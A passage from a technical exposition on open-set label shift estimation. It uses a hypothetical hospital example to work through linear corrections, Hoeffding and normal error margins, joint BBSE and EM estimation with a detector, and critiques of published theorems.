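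The formula can return impossible values. If the hospital's detector accepted 91% of patients, the estimated known share would be 1.01. Sampling error easily explains that, and Forman's method clips such estimates to the possible range. An acceptance rate of 97% would be harder to explain, since it is well above 90%, the highest rate expected from any mixture of inputs accepted at 90% and 10%. Edwards and colleagues point out that an impossible estimate may mean the error rates come from a population unlike the one under study. A possible estimate doesn't show that the rates are right, because wrong rates can easily produce a plausible share.

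### How much sampling error to expect

The user can only estimate the three averages, by averaging over the source sample ($\hat\mu_1$), the reference set ($\hat\mu_0$) and the target sample ($\hat\rho'$). The known share computed from these estimates is $\hat\rho_t$. By *Hoeffding's inequality*, the average of $n$ independent values between 0 and 1 differs from its expected value by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$.

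Let $n$ be the size of the smallest sample. Each of the three averages can miss by $\varepsilon$ or more, so the probability that at least one of them does is at most $6e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this to 0.05 gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\log 120}{2n}},$$

which is 0.049 for samples of 1,000 each. With 95% confidence, all three averages are then within $\varepsilon$ of the truth.

To see what this implies for the known share, subtract $\rho_t$ from its estimate and use $\rho' = \rho_t\mu_1 + (1-\rho_t)\mu_0$:

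$$\hat\rho_t - \rho_t = \frac{(\hat\rho' - \rho') - \rho_t(\hat\mu_1 - \mu_1) - (1-\rho_t)(\hat\mu_0 - \mu_0)}{\hat\mu_1 - \hat\mu_0}.$$

The numerator is at most $\varepsilon + \rho_t\varepsilon + (1-\rho_t)\varepsilon = 2\varepsilon$ in size. The denominator can be smaller than the true gap by up to $2\varepsilon$, if $\hat\mu_1$ and $\hat\mu_0$ err towards each other. As long as $|\mu_1 - \mu_0| > 2\varepsilon$, it follows that

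$$|\hat\rho_t - \rho_t| \leq \frac{2\varepsilon}{|\mu_1 - \mu_0| - 2\varepsilon}.$$

This form of the bound is derived here and differs from the published one. Ye and colleagues state

$$|\hat\rho_t - \rho_t| \leq \frac{1}{|\mu_1-\mu_0|}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$. Their proof sets $\delta = e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, which makes the right-hand side $2\varepsilon/|\mu_1 - \mu_0|$. Each of their three inequalities can fail with probability $2\delta$, so the argument supports only $1 - 6\delta$. A user who picks $\delta = 0.025$ to get 95% confidence has a proof for 85%.

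The proof also shifts $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ in the same direction to account for their errors, which leaves the gap between them unchanged. Suppose the hospital has no unknown inputs, so the true acceptance rate is 0.90, and each average is off by 0.05 in the worst direction: $\hat\rho' = 0.95$, $\hat\mu_1 = 0.85$ and $\hat\mu_0 = 0.15$. The estimate is then $0.80/0.70 = 1.14$, and its error of 0.14 exceeds the published width, $2\varepsilon/|\mu_1-\mu_0| = 0.125$. The flaw is minor in practice, because the width can fail this way only when the estimate is below 0 or above 1. Clipping the estimate to $[0,1]$ makes the width valid again, with probability $1 - 6\delta$.

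Both versions are cautious. The usual alternative is the normal approximation, for which Rogan and Gladen gave a variance formula. In the notation used here, for a detector with a threshold, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\rho_t) \approx \frac{1}{(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2}\left[\frac{\rho'(1-\rho')}{n_t} + \frac{\rho_t^2\,\mu_1(1-\mu_1)}{n_s} + \frac{(1-\rho_t)^2\,\mu_0(1-\mu_0)}{n_o}\right],$$

where $n_t$, $n_s$ and $n_o$ are the sizes of the target sample, the source sample and the reference set. For the hospital, the 95% margins are:

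| Size of each sample | Hoeffding bound derived above | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.63 | ±0.12 |
| 1,000 | ±0.14 | ±0.04 |
| 10,000 | ±0.04 | ±0.01 |

The Hoeffding bound is wider because it assumes that the outputs vary as much as possible and that the errors in all three averages combine in the worst way. The normal approximation uses the actual variances and accounts for independent errors partly cancelling. For the weak detector, which accepts 60% of known inputs and 50% of unknown ones, even the normal approximation gives a margin of ±0.40 with 1,000 inputs per sample. Reducing the margin to ±0.04 takes about 100,000 inputs per sample.

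The formula also shows which sample contributes most to the uncertainty. Edwards and colleagues apply it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. With a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969, the corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance comes from the specificity, because the validation study had only 32 people without HIV and nearly everyone in the survey is HIV-negative. In the hospital, by contrast, only 20% of patients have the unknown disease, so an error in $\mu_0$ gets a weight of 0.2. Cutting the reference set from 1,000 cases to 50 widens the margin only from 0.039 to 0.044. This helps when reference cases are hard to find, provided the 50 are representative.

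Thresholding loses little precision in a case like this. Suppose the raw scores of known and unknown inputs follow bell curves of equal width, and a threshold halfway between them gives acceptance rates of 0.9 and 0.1. If the hospital has 1,000 target patients and knows the exact averages for known and unknown inputs, its estimate of the known share has a standard error of 0.017 when it counts acceptances and 0.018 when it averages the raw scores.

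These margins assume that the samples are independent and that the detector was fixed before anyone drew them. A user who fits the logistic curve should therefore estimate $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ on data not used for the fit. Ziegler and Czyż note that outbreaks make cases correlated, so independence is doubtful in an epidemic. The hospital's true uncertainty about the wider population would then be larger than either column in the table shows.

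### When the detector accepts some known classes more often than others

Suppose the hospital's detector accepts 95% of patients with A and 85% of patients with B, instead of accepting both equally often as before. In the source, where A and B are equally common, $\mu_1$ is still 0.90. But 90% of the hospital's patients with a known disease have B, so the detector accepts only $0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.85 = 86\%$ of them. It accepts $0.8 \times 0.86 + 0.2 \times 0.10 = 70.8\%$ of all patients, and the linear correction gives a known share of $(0.708 - 0.10)/0.80 = 0.76$. The hospital therefore estimates that 24% of its patients have the new disease, when the true figure is 20%.

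In general, if the true average output on known target inputs is $\mu_1^t = \sum_j \pi_j a_j$, the correction converges to

$$\rho_t \cdot \frac{\mu_1^t - \mu_0}{\mu_1 - \mu_0}.$$

The error multiplies the known share, so it is largest when there are no unknown inputs at all. The table keeps $\pi = (0.1, 0.9)$ and $\mu_0 = 0.1$ and varies the acceptance rates of the two diseases around the same source average:

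| Accepts A | Accepts B | Average on the hospital's known inputs | Estimate when the known share is 0.80 | Estimate when it is 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 95% | 85% | 86% | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| 100% | 80% | 82% | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| 85% | 95% | 94% | 0.84 | 1.05, or 1.00 after clipping |

In the second row, a hospital with no cases of the new disease would estimate that 5% of its patients have it. More data would make the hospital more confident in this estimate without correcting it. With 10,000 inputs in each sample, the bias of 0.04 is about three times the normal margin.

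Unequal acceptance rates seem to be common. In Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the measurements cover seven image classifiers. For each detector, one threshold was chosen to accept 95% of known images overall. These are the results for detectors that use the largest logit:

| Known images | Classes | Lowest acceptance rate | Highest acceptance rate | Unknown images accepted |
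|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, WideResNet | 10 | 91.2% | 97.5% | 39% |
| CIFAR100, WideResNet | 100 | 83.8% | 100% | 73% |
| German traffic signs, AlexNet | 43 | 75.9% | 100% | 33% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 1,000 | 72.9% | 100% | 57% |

These figures appear to group images by the class that the classifier predicts, whereas the correction depends on acceptance rates by true class. The two groupings are similar for an accurate classifier, but the highest and lowest rates may differ. The last column determines the gap between $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$, which is about $0.95 - 0.57 = 0.38$ for ImageNet. With that gap, if the average acceptance rate of known images falls by one point, the estimated known share falls by up to 2.6 points.

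The change in the average acceptance rate depends on which classes become more common. Guarrera and colleagues simulated random changes in class frequencies on CIFAR10 and report that the rate at which the detector rejects known images deviated by about one point. Random changes should matter less with more classes, because high and low acceptance rates average out. If all possible class proportions are equally likely, the average acceptance rate has a standard deviation of $s/\sqrt{K+1}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the rates across classes. The measured values of $s$ give 0.6 points for CIFAR10 and 0.15 points for ImageNet. But a real shift may well increase the share of the classes that the detector handles badly. In the hospital, one disease has become nine times as common as the other, so the differences in acceptance rate do not average out.

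Guarrera and colleagues propose a separate threshold for each predicted class, chosen so that the detector accepts 95% of the source images assigned to that class. A black-box user can set these thresholds with raw detector scores and the classifier's decisions. They make acceptance rates nearly equal across predicted classes, but not necessarily across true classes. If misclassified images tend to get low detector scores, a true class that the classifier often gets wrong will still have a lower acceptance rate. Setting separate thresholds also requires enough source examples in every class. On ImageNet, the separate thresholds raised the share of unknown images that the detector accepts from 57% to 65%, which narrows the gap between the acceptance rates for known and unknown images and increases sampling error.

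When a test works better in some groups than in others, epidemiologists estimate its sensitivity and specificity for each group and apply the matching values. This requires knowing which group each person belongs to. In the hospital, the groups are the diseases that the classifier is meant to identify, so each patient's group isn't known in advance.

### Solving for all the shares together

The hospital does not need the equal-acceptance condition if it estimates the class proportions and the known share together. It combines the classifier and the detector into one model whose $K+1$ possible outputs are "accepted and labelled as class $i$" for each known class, and "rejected". It then treats the unknown inputs as one more class, with the reference set as its labelled examples, and applies BBSE.

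Let $M_{ij}$ be the fraction of inputs from class $j$ that get output $i$. Labelled source data give the first $K$ columns, and the reference set gives the last. Let $r_i$ be the fraction of target inputs that get output $i$. Then

$$r = M\theta, \qquad \theta = (\rho_t\pi_1, \ldots, \rho_t\pi_K, 1-\rho_t).$$

For the hospital, take the detector that accepts 95% of patients with A and 85% of those with B, and the classifier that is right 75% of the time. Suppose that acceptance is unrelated to the classifier's label within each disease, and that the classifier labels 70% of patients with the new disease as A. The equations are

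$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.224 \\ 0.484 \\ 0.292 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7125 & 0.2125 & 0.07 \\ 0.2375 & 0.6375 & 0.03 \\ 0.05 & 0.15 & 0.90 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \theta_A \\ \theta_B \\ \theta_{\text{new}} \end{pmatrix},$$

where the rows are "accepted as A", "accepted as B" and "rejected". The solution is $\theta = (0.08, 0.72, 0.20)$. The known share is therefore 0.80, and dividing the first two entries by it gives $\pi = (0.1, 0.9)$. BBSE without the extra row and column estimated $\pi_A$ as 0.26, and the linear correction estimated the known share as 0.76. Solving the equations together removes both errors. The assumption that acceptance is unrelated to the label only made the numbers easy to compute. In practice the user counts the entries of $M$ directly, and any relation between the two models' outputs is already in the counts.

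Correcting the known share makes the estimate somewhat less precise. With 500 source patients for each disease, 1,000 reference cases and 1,000 target patients, the 95% margin of error grows from about ±0.04 to about ±0.05. The correction is still worthwhile here because it removes a bias of 0.04.

The equations have a unique solution only if $M$ is invertible, which means that no class, including the unknown one, has an output distribution that is a weighted combination of the others. If the unknown inputs produced the same outputs as an equal mixture of A and B, no amount of target data could distinguish the two. When $K = 1$, $M$ is a 2×2 matrix with determinant $\mu_1 - \mu_0$, and solving the equations gives the linear correction. With more classes, $\mu_1 \neq \mu_0$ is not exactly the right condition. For example, if the detector accepts 95% of patients with A, 85% with B and 90% with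 the new disease, then $\mu_1 = \mu_0$ and the linear correction divides by zero. $M$ is still invertible, because the classifier labels 70% of the new patients as A, compared with half of an equal mixture of A and B. But the solution is too noisy to be useful, because the standard error of the known share is above 0.3 with 1,000 target patients. A user should therefore compute the expected standard error as well as check that $M$ is invertible.

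The combined model can have more than $K+1$ outputs. Ziegler and Czyż note that the proportions can be recovered when the matrix has more rows than columns, as long as its rank equals the number of classes. The hospital could keep the classifier's label for rejected patients too, or split the detector's scores into several ranges, and then solve the equations by least squares. This can help when the labels of rejected patients still carry information about A and B, but it requires estimating more frequencies from the same data.

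The matrix is hard to estimate when there are many classes. With 100 known classes, there are 10,100 frequencies to estimate, and the column for a rare class may depend on a handful of source examples. The estimated shares can also be negative, as with ordinary BBSE. The method still needs the reference set to estimate the acceptance rate of unknown inputs, and now also how often the classifier gives each label to the accepted ones.

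## Estimating all proportions jointly and correcting the classifier

The linear equations use only counts of which class the classifier picked and whether the detector accepted the input. The models' full probabilities contain more information, and EM can use them here as it did for the known classes alone. Ye and colleagues combine the classifier and the detector into one model with $K+1$ classes. Their method works out the share of known-class inputs on which the detector's probabilities are based, runs EM to estimate $\pi$ and $\rho_t$, and then adjusts $\rho_t$ with the linear correction. A formula then uses these estimates to correct the probabilities for each input.

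### One model with K + 1 classes

The detector gives the chance that an input is known, and the classifier gives the chance of each class if it is. Multiplying them gives a vector of $K+1$ probabilities that sum to one:

$$\tilde f(x) = \big(h(x)f(x)_1,\; \ldots,\; h(x)f(x)_K,\; 1-h(x)\big).$$

A patient with $f(x) = (0.6, 0.4)$ and $h(x) = 0.9$ gets 0.54 for A, 0.36 for B and 0.10 for an unknown disease. The proportions get the same treatment:

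$$\tilde c = (\rho_s c_1, \ldots, \rho_s c_K, 1-\rho_s), \qquad \tilde\pi = (\rho_t \pi_1, \ldots, \rho_t \pi_K, 1-\rho_t).$$

Ye and colleagues assume that $f(x)_j$ is the true source probability of class $j$ for a known input $x$, and that $h(x)$ is the true source probability that $x$ is known. They also assume that inputs within each class have the same distribution in source and target, and this includes the unknown class. Bayes' theorem then lets them write the target distribution in terms of the two models' outputs:

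$$p_t(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{K+1} \tilde\pi_j\, p_s(x \mid y=j) = p_s(x) \sum_{j=1}^{K+1} \frac{\tilde\pi_j}{\tilde c_j}\, \tilde f(x)_j.$$

The factor $p_s(x)$ does not depend on the proportions, so it drops out of the maximisation. Up to a constant, the log-likelihood of $N$ target inputs is

$$\ell(\pi,\rho_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\left[\frac{\rho_t}{\rho_s}\, h(x_i) \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{\pi_j}{c_j} f(x_i)_j + \frac{1-\rho_t}{1-\rho_s}\,\big(1-h(x_i)\big)\right].$$

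This is the closed-set likelihood with one more class. If $h(x_i) = 1$ for every input, the log-likelihood is the sum of a term that depends only on $\rho_t$ and the closed-set log-likelihood for $\pi$. If $h(x_i)$ is close to 0, patient $i$ has almost no influence on the estimated proportions of A and B.

### The known share behind the detector's probabilities

The "source" in the formula is an imaginary population that mixes source inputs with inputs like those in the reference set, in the proportion $\rho_s$ to $1-\rho_s$. The formula uses this mixture because the detector's probabilities depend on the share of unknown inputs in the population used to calibrate it. When the hospital's detector accepts an input, the chance that the input is known is 0.90 if half the population is known, and 0.99 if 90% of it is. The source data alone contain no unknown inputs, so using them would make $\rho_s$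 equal to 1, and the formula would divide by zero because it divides by $1-\rho_s$.

If the detector is calibrated for this population, its average output there equals the known share:

$$\rho_s = \rho_s\,\mu_1 + (1-\rho_s)\,\mu_0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \rho_s = \frac{\mu_0}{1-\mu_1+\mu_0}.$$

With the hospital's acceptance rates of 0.9 and 0.1, $\rho_s = 0.1/0.2 = 0.5$. Replacing the detector's ones and zeros with the calibrated outputs 0.9 and 0.1 changes the averages to 0.82 and 0.18 but leaves $\rho_s$ at 0.5.

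This is the formula for the only share at which classify and count is unbiased, applied to the known inputs. It returns a number for any detector, calibrated or not, because it finds the known share at which the detector's average output would be right. That number does not turn an uncalibrated detector's individual outputs into correct probabilities.

The formula is useful when the detector came ready-made and nobody recorded how its builder calibrated it. A user who fitted the logistic curve can get $\rho_s$ from the sizes of the two data files instead.

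Ye and colleagues extend the idea to models with more classes. Let $\mu_{jk}$ be the average probability that the model gives class $j$ on inputs from class $k$. The class proportions $p$ on which its probabilities are based then satisfy $p = \mu p$. Suppose a vendor does not disclose the class balance of its training data. The hospital finds that the classifier gives A an average probability of 0.7 on patients with A and 0.2 on patients with B. Solving $p_A = 0.7\,p_A + 0.2\,(1-p_A)$ gives $p_A = 0.4$, which the hospital can use for $c_A$ if the classifier is calibrated. The method doesn't work for a perfect classifier, because $\mu$ is then the identity matrix and every $p$ solves the equation.

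#### The error bound for ρ_s

Ye and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 bounds the sampling error of $\hat\rho_s$, the value computed from the estimated averages:

$$|\hat\rho_s - \rho_s| \leq \frac{1}{1-\mu_1+\mu_0}\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the size of the smaller of the source sample and the reference set. The paper states that this holds with probability at least $1-2\delta$. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality once for $\mu_1$ and once for $\mu_0$, and each use can fail with probability $2\delta$, so it supports $1-4\delta$. The width itself is correct. As in Theorem 4.4, the proof shifts both averages in the same direction, but here that really is the worst case, because $\rho_s$ rises when either average rises.

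For 95% confidence, $\delta$ must be 0.0125. With 1,000 inputs in each sample, the square root is 0.047. This is multiplied by 5 for the hospital's detector, which gives a margin of ±0.23. For a much better detector, with $\mu_1 = 0.99$ and $\mu_0 = 0.01$, the factor is 50 and the margin is ±2.3, which is useless for a number between 0 and 1.

The bound gets worse for better detectors because $\rho_s$ depends only on the detector's mistakes. With two samples of equal size and a thresholded detector, $\hat\rho_s$ is the number of wrongly accepted unknown inputs divided by the total number of mistakes. The better detector makes about ten mistakes of each kind in 1,000 inputs, so $\rho_s$ is estimated from only about twenty mistakes. The normal approximation gives a margin of ±0.22, compared with ±0.07 for the hospital's detector. The estimate is therefore less precise for the better detector,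 although the bound exaggerates the difference.

The estimate of $\rho_s$ also matters less as the detector improves. If $h$ takes only the values 0 and 1, $\rho_s$ enters each term of the log-likelihood only as an additive constant, either $-\log\rho_s$ or $-\log(1-\rho_s)$, so it doesn't affect where the maximum is. It does matter for outputs between 0 and 1. With a single known class, calibrated outputs of 0.9 and 0.1, and the correct $\rho_s$ of 0.5, EM finds the true known share of 0.80. It would give 0.75 with $\rho_s = 0.6$ and 0.87 with $\rho_s = 0.4$. For the better detector, whose calibrated outputs are 0.99 and 0.01, using 0.6 changes the estimate only from 0.80 to 0.796.

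### The open-set EM algorithm

The algorithm alternates between the same two steps as before. The E-step computes corrected probabilities for each input from the current proportions:

$$g_{ij} = \frac{(\tilde\pi_j/\tilde c_j)\,\tilde f(x_i)_j}{\sum_{l=1}^{K+1} (\tilde\pi_l/\tilde c_l)\,\tilde f(x_i)_l}, \qquad j = 1, \ldots, K+1.$$

The M-step computes new proportions from those probabilities:

$$\rho_t = \frac{N - \sum_i g_{i,K+1}}{N}, \qquad \pi_j = \frac{\sum_i g_{ij}}{N - \sum_i g_{i,K+1}}, \qquad j = 1, \ldots, K.$$

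The quantity $N - \sum_i g_{i,K+1}$ is the expected number of known inputs. The M-step divides this number by $N$ to get the known share, and divides the expected number of inputs in each known class by this number to get the class proportions. Ye and colleagues start from $\pi = c$ and $\rho_t = \rho_s$ and run 100 rounds. Every starting proportion must be positive, because a class whose proportion is 0 gets probability 0 for every input in the E-step, so its proportion stays at 0.

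Consider four patients, with $c = (0.5, 0.5)$ and $\rho_s = 0.5$. At the start all the ratios $\tilde\pi_j/\tilde c_j$ are 1, so the E-step of round 1 returns $\tilde f(x)$ unchanged. The probabilities in the table are for A, B and unknown, in that order:

| Patient | $f(x)$ | $h(x)$ | E-step, round 1 | E-step, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.9 | (0.72, 0.18, 0.10) | (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) |
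| 2 | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.9 | (0.27, 0.63, 0.10) | (0.22, 0.74, 0.04) |
| 3 | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.9 | (0.09, 0.81, 0.10) | (0.07, 0.89, 0.04) |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.1 | (0.06, 0.04, 0.90) | (0.10, 0.10, 0.80) |
| Sum | | | (1.14, 1.66, 1.20) | (1.08, 1.98, 0.93) |

After round 1, the expected number of patients with a known disease is $4 - 1.20 = 2.80$. The M-step sets $\rho_t = 2.80/4 = 0.70$ and $\pi_A = 1.14/2.80 = 0.41$. The ratios for the next E-step are 1.14 for A, 1.66 for B and 0.60 for unknown. They lower every patient's probability of an unknown disease and raise the probability of B relative to A. After round 2, $\rho_t$ is 0.77 and $\pi_A$ is 0.35.

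Patient 4 adds only 0.06 to the count of A in the first round here, whereas the patient would have added 0.6 under the closed-set algorithm.

#### What the convergence theorem covers

Ye and colleagues' Theorem 4.3 states that the negative log-likelihood is convex in $\tilde\pi$ and that EM converges to a maximum likelihood estimate. The convexity argument that Alexandari and colleagues gave for known classes also applies here. The negative log-likelihood is also convex in $\pi$ and in $\rho_t$ separately, but it need not be convex in the pair, because the two appear as a product. Still, each $\tilde\pi$ with a positive known share corresponds to exactly one pair, so any local maximum of the likelihood over the pair is also a global one.

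The theorem does not guarantee a unique maximum. If the classifier gave every patient probabilities $(0.5, 0.5)$ for A and B, all values of $\pi$ would fit the data equally well, and EM would leave $\pi$ at its starting value. The theorem also does not bound the distance between the maximum and the true proportions. Ye's thesis also describes the result as convergence to a maximum likelihood estimate "under reasonable assumptions".

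#### Priors on the class proportions and the known share

With many classes, the open-set version needs the same stabilising as the closed-set one. Ye and colleagues put a Dirichlet prior with parameters $\alpha_1, \ldots, \alpha_K$ on $\pi$. They also allow a Beta prior, a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1, on $\rho_t$. With Beta parameters $a$ and $b$, the M-step becomes

$$\pi_j = \frac{\sum_i g_{ij} + \alpha_j - 1}{N - \sum_i g_{i,K+1} + \sum_{l=1}^K(\alpha_l-1)}, \qquad \rho_t = \frac{N - \sum_i g_{i,K+1} + a - 1}{N + a + b - 2}.$$

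The Beta prior has the same effect as adding $a-1$ patients who certainly have a known disease and $b-1$ who certainly have an unknown one. When all the parameters are greater than 1, the objective is strictly convex in $\pi$ and in $\rho_t$, each taken separately. The E-step does not change. (The printed algorithm for this version sums its denominator over only $K$ classes, but the derivation shows that the sum must include the unknown class.)

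Separate priors let a user smooth the class proportions without assuming anything about how common unknown inputs are. A single Dirichlet prior on all $K+1$ proportions would be simpler, but with 100 known classes and every parameter equal to 2, it would add 100 imaginary known inputs and only one unknown one, pulling the known share towards 0.99. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, 2022) uses a similar single prior, over every combination of class and metadata, in a closed-set problem.

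In their experiments, Ye and colleagues put no prior on $\rho_t$ and set the Dirichlet parameters with the heuristic from MAPLS, their closed-set method. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* criticises this heuristic because it gives all classes equal Dirichlet parameters in each round and because its update equations are based on experience rather than derived. The open-set method therefore has both problems.

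### The corrected classifier

Once the estimates are ready, correcting an input takes one more E-step. Multiply each probability by the ratio of its new proportion to its old one, then divide by the sum:

$$g(x)_j = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\frac{\rho_t\,\pi_j}{\rho_s\,c_j}\,h(x)f(x)_j \;\;\text{for known classes}, \qquad g(x)_{K+1} = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\frac{1-\rho_t}{1-\rho_s}\,\big(1-h(x)\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the $K+1$ probabilities sum to one.

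In the hospital, the ratio is $0.08/0.25 = 0.32$ for A, $0.72/0.25 = 2.88$ for B and $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$ for an unknown disease. The patient with $f(x) = (0.6, 0.4)$ and $h(x) = 0.9$ had combined probabilities of $(0.54, 0.36, 0.10)$. Multiplying each by its ratio gives $(0.173, 1.037, 0.040)$. Dividing by the sum, 1.25, gives about $(0.14, 0.83, 0.03)$, so the most likely diagnosis changes from A to B.

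Other outputs give:

| $f(x)$ | $h(x)$ | A | B | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| (0.95, 0.05) | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.09 |

The patients in the top and bottom rows have the same detector output, but the one in the bottom row is almost three times as likely to have an unknown disease. That patient looks like a typical case of A, and A has become rare, so a known disease is now a much less plausible explanation. Correcting the detector's output with $\rho_t$ alone, and the classifier's with $\pi$ alone, would give both patients a probability of about 0.03 of having an unknown disease.

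The correction also changes which inputs the combined model flags. For a patient with $f(x) = (0.6, 0.4)$, the uncorrected model gives "unknown" the highest of the three probabilities when $h(x)$ is below 0.63. After the correction, $h(x)$ has to be below 0.26, because unknown diseases are less common than the detector's probabilities implied and B is much more common.

This part of the correction has no effect when the detector outputs only 0 and 1. An accepted input gets probability 0 of being unknown and a rejected one gets probability 1, whatever $\rho_s$ and $\rho_t$ are. For accepted inputs, the formula reduces to reweighting $f(x)$ by $\pi_j/c_j$. The hospital can still report the estimated known share, but the estimate doesn't affect any patient's diagnosis. To correct a thresholded detector in this way, a user must first replace its outputs of 1 and 0 with values such as 0.9 and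 0.1.

### How well calibrated the two models have to be

No real detector outputs the exact probability that an input is known, but the method can work without it. With the imaginary source population, the problem is ordinary label shift with $K+1$ classes, so the consistency result of Garg and colleagues for known classes applies if the combined vector $\tilde f(x)$ is canonically calibrated in that population and the $K+1$ classes have linearly independent output distributions.

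The combined vector has to be calibrated, and calibrating each model separately does not guarantee this. For example, the hospital's classifier, which outputs $(0.75, 0.25)$ or $(0.25, 0.75)$, and the detector, which outputs 0.9 or 0.1, are each calibrated. As before, the classifier labels 70% of the new patients as A, and acceptance is unrelated to the label within each disease. In the imaginary population, half of the patients with known diseases get the label A. The accepted patients labelled A therefore include a larger share of unknown cases than those labelled B. The true chance of a known disease is 0.87 for accepted patients labelled A and 0.94 for those labelled B, but the detector outputs 0.9 for both.

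With unlimited target data, EM would settle at these estimates:

| Algorithm and detector outputs | $\pi_A$ | Known share |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-set EM, no detector | 0.26 | 1 by assumption |
| Open-set EM, outputs 1 and 0 | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| Open-set EM, outputs 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| Open-set EM, detector calibrated separately for each label | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| True values | 0.10 | 0.80 |

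Adding the detector removes most of the error in $\pi_A$ even when its outputs are crude. With outputs of 1 and 0, EM leaves the rejected patients out of its estimate of $\pi$, which gives the same 0.12 as running BBSE on the accepted patients alone. With outputs of 0.9 and 0.1, the known share is nearly right. But the rejected patients, 58% of whom have the label A, still count a little towards A and B, which makes the estimate of $\pi_A$ slightly worse.

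Calibrating the detector separately for each predicted label removes both errors in this example. A black-box user can do this by mixing held-out source inputs with reference inputs in a chosen proportion, then finding, for each label, what fraction of the accepted inputs and what fraction of the rejected inputs are known. The chosen proportion is $\rho_s$, so the user doesn't have to estimate it from the acceptance rates. With 100 classes, the counts for each label would be small, and a smoother calibration method would be necessary. Solving the linear equations of the previous section doesn't require this calibration, because the matrix already contains the frequencies of every combination of label and acceptance. Choosing between calibration and the linear equations is the same as choosing between EM and BBSE for known classes.

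### Adjusting the known share after EM

Ye and colleagues expect the detector's calibration to fail, particularly on large datasets, and they add the linear correction for this reason. They apply it to EM's estimate of the known share:

$$\hat\rho_t^{*} = \frac{\hat\rho_t^{\,\text{EM}} - \hat\mu_0}{\hat\mu_1 - \hat\mu_0}.$$

Theorem 4.4, however, is about the average of $h$ over the target inputs, so the step from one to the other requires the two quantities to be equal. Lemma C.3, in the paper's supplement, proves this if $h$ takes only the values 0 and 1 and the class proportions have not changed ($\pi = c$).

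The second of these conditions is unnecessary. When $h$ is 0 or 1, the log-likelihood is the sum of a part that depends only on $\rho_t$ and a part that depends only on $\pi$. If $N_1$ is the number of accepted inputs, the first part is $N_1\log\rho_t + (N-N_1)\log(1-\rho_t)$, which is largest at $N_1/N$, the average of $h$, whatever $\pi$ is. For a thresholded detector, the adjustment is therefore exactly the linear correction and has the same guarantee under the same conditions.

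For outputs between 0 and 1, the adjustment is a heuristic, and it can do harm. Suppose there is a single known class, so that the classifier plays no part, and the detector makes the same decisions as before but expresses them with different numbers. The true known share is 0.80:

| Outputs for accepted and rejected inputs | Average output | EM estimate | EM estimate after the adjustment | Linear correction of the average output |
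|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.740 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.730 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.692 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.80 |

In the last row the detector is calibrated, so EM has already accounted for its mistakes, and the adjustment corrects for them again. A hospital that started with the right estimate would conclude that only 3% of its patients have the new disease. If it used that share in the corrected classifier, the classifier would give the patient with $f(x) = (0.6, 0.4)$ and $h(x) = 0.1$ a 26% chance of an unknown disease instead of 73%, and the most likely diagnosis would be B.

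Ye and colleagues threshold the detector's scores in their experiments on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, so the step is exact there. On CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 they rescale the scores with a logistic function, so the step is a heuristic. It should work reasonably well when most of the rescaled scores are close to 0 or 1, as in the middle row. A user can avoid the issue by applying the linear correction to the average of $h$. Theorem 4.4 covers this correction, and it takes no extra work. A large difference between its result and EM's estimate would suggest that the combined vector is not calibrated, that acceptance rates differ between classes, or that the reference set is unrepresentative.

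The adjustment also does not change the EM estimate of $\pi$. With outputs of 1 and 0, the known share improves from 0.74 to 0.80, but $\pi_A$ stays at 0.12. Running EM again with the known share fixed at 0.80 would not help, because for this detector the likelihood for $\pi$ does not contain $\rho_t$.

### From separate bounds to a bound on the whole procedure

Ye and colleagues bound the sampling error of $\hat\rho_s$ and of the linear correction, but not the error of EM's estimate of $\pi$ or the corrected classifier's loss of accuracy. Combining the two published bounds would not supply the missing ones, since $\pi$ appears in neither published bound.

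Part of what is missing already exists for known classes. Write $\tilde w_j = \tilde\pi_j/\tilde c_j$ for the ratios that the correction uses. The error bound of Garg and colleagues, applied to $K+1$ classes, has the form

$$\|\hat{w} - \tilde w\| \leq \frac{1}{\sigma}\, O_p\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\right) + \frac{C}{\sigma}\, \mathcal{E}(\tilde f).$$

The first term is sampling error, which shrinks as the number $N$ of target inputs grows ($O_p(1/\sqrt N)$ means "of the order of $1/\sqrt N$, with high probability"). More target data do not reduce the second term, which is proportional to $\mathcal{E}(\tilde f)$, the root mean squared calibration error of the combined vector in the imaginary source population. Both terms grow as $\sigma$ shrinks, where $\sigma$ measures how well the model's outputs distinguish the classes and is 0 if the outputs for one class are indistinguishable from a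 mixture of the others. The result also requires that no target input is nearly impossible, according to the outputs, under the estimated or the true ratios.

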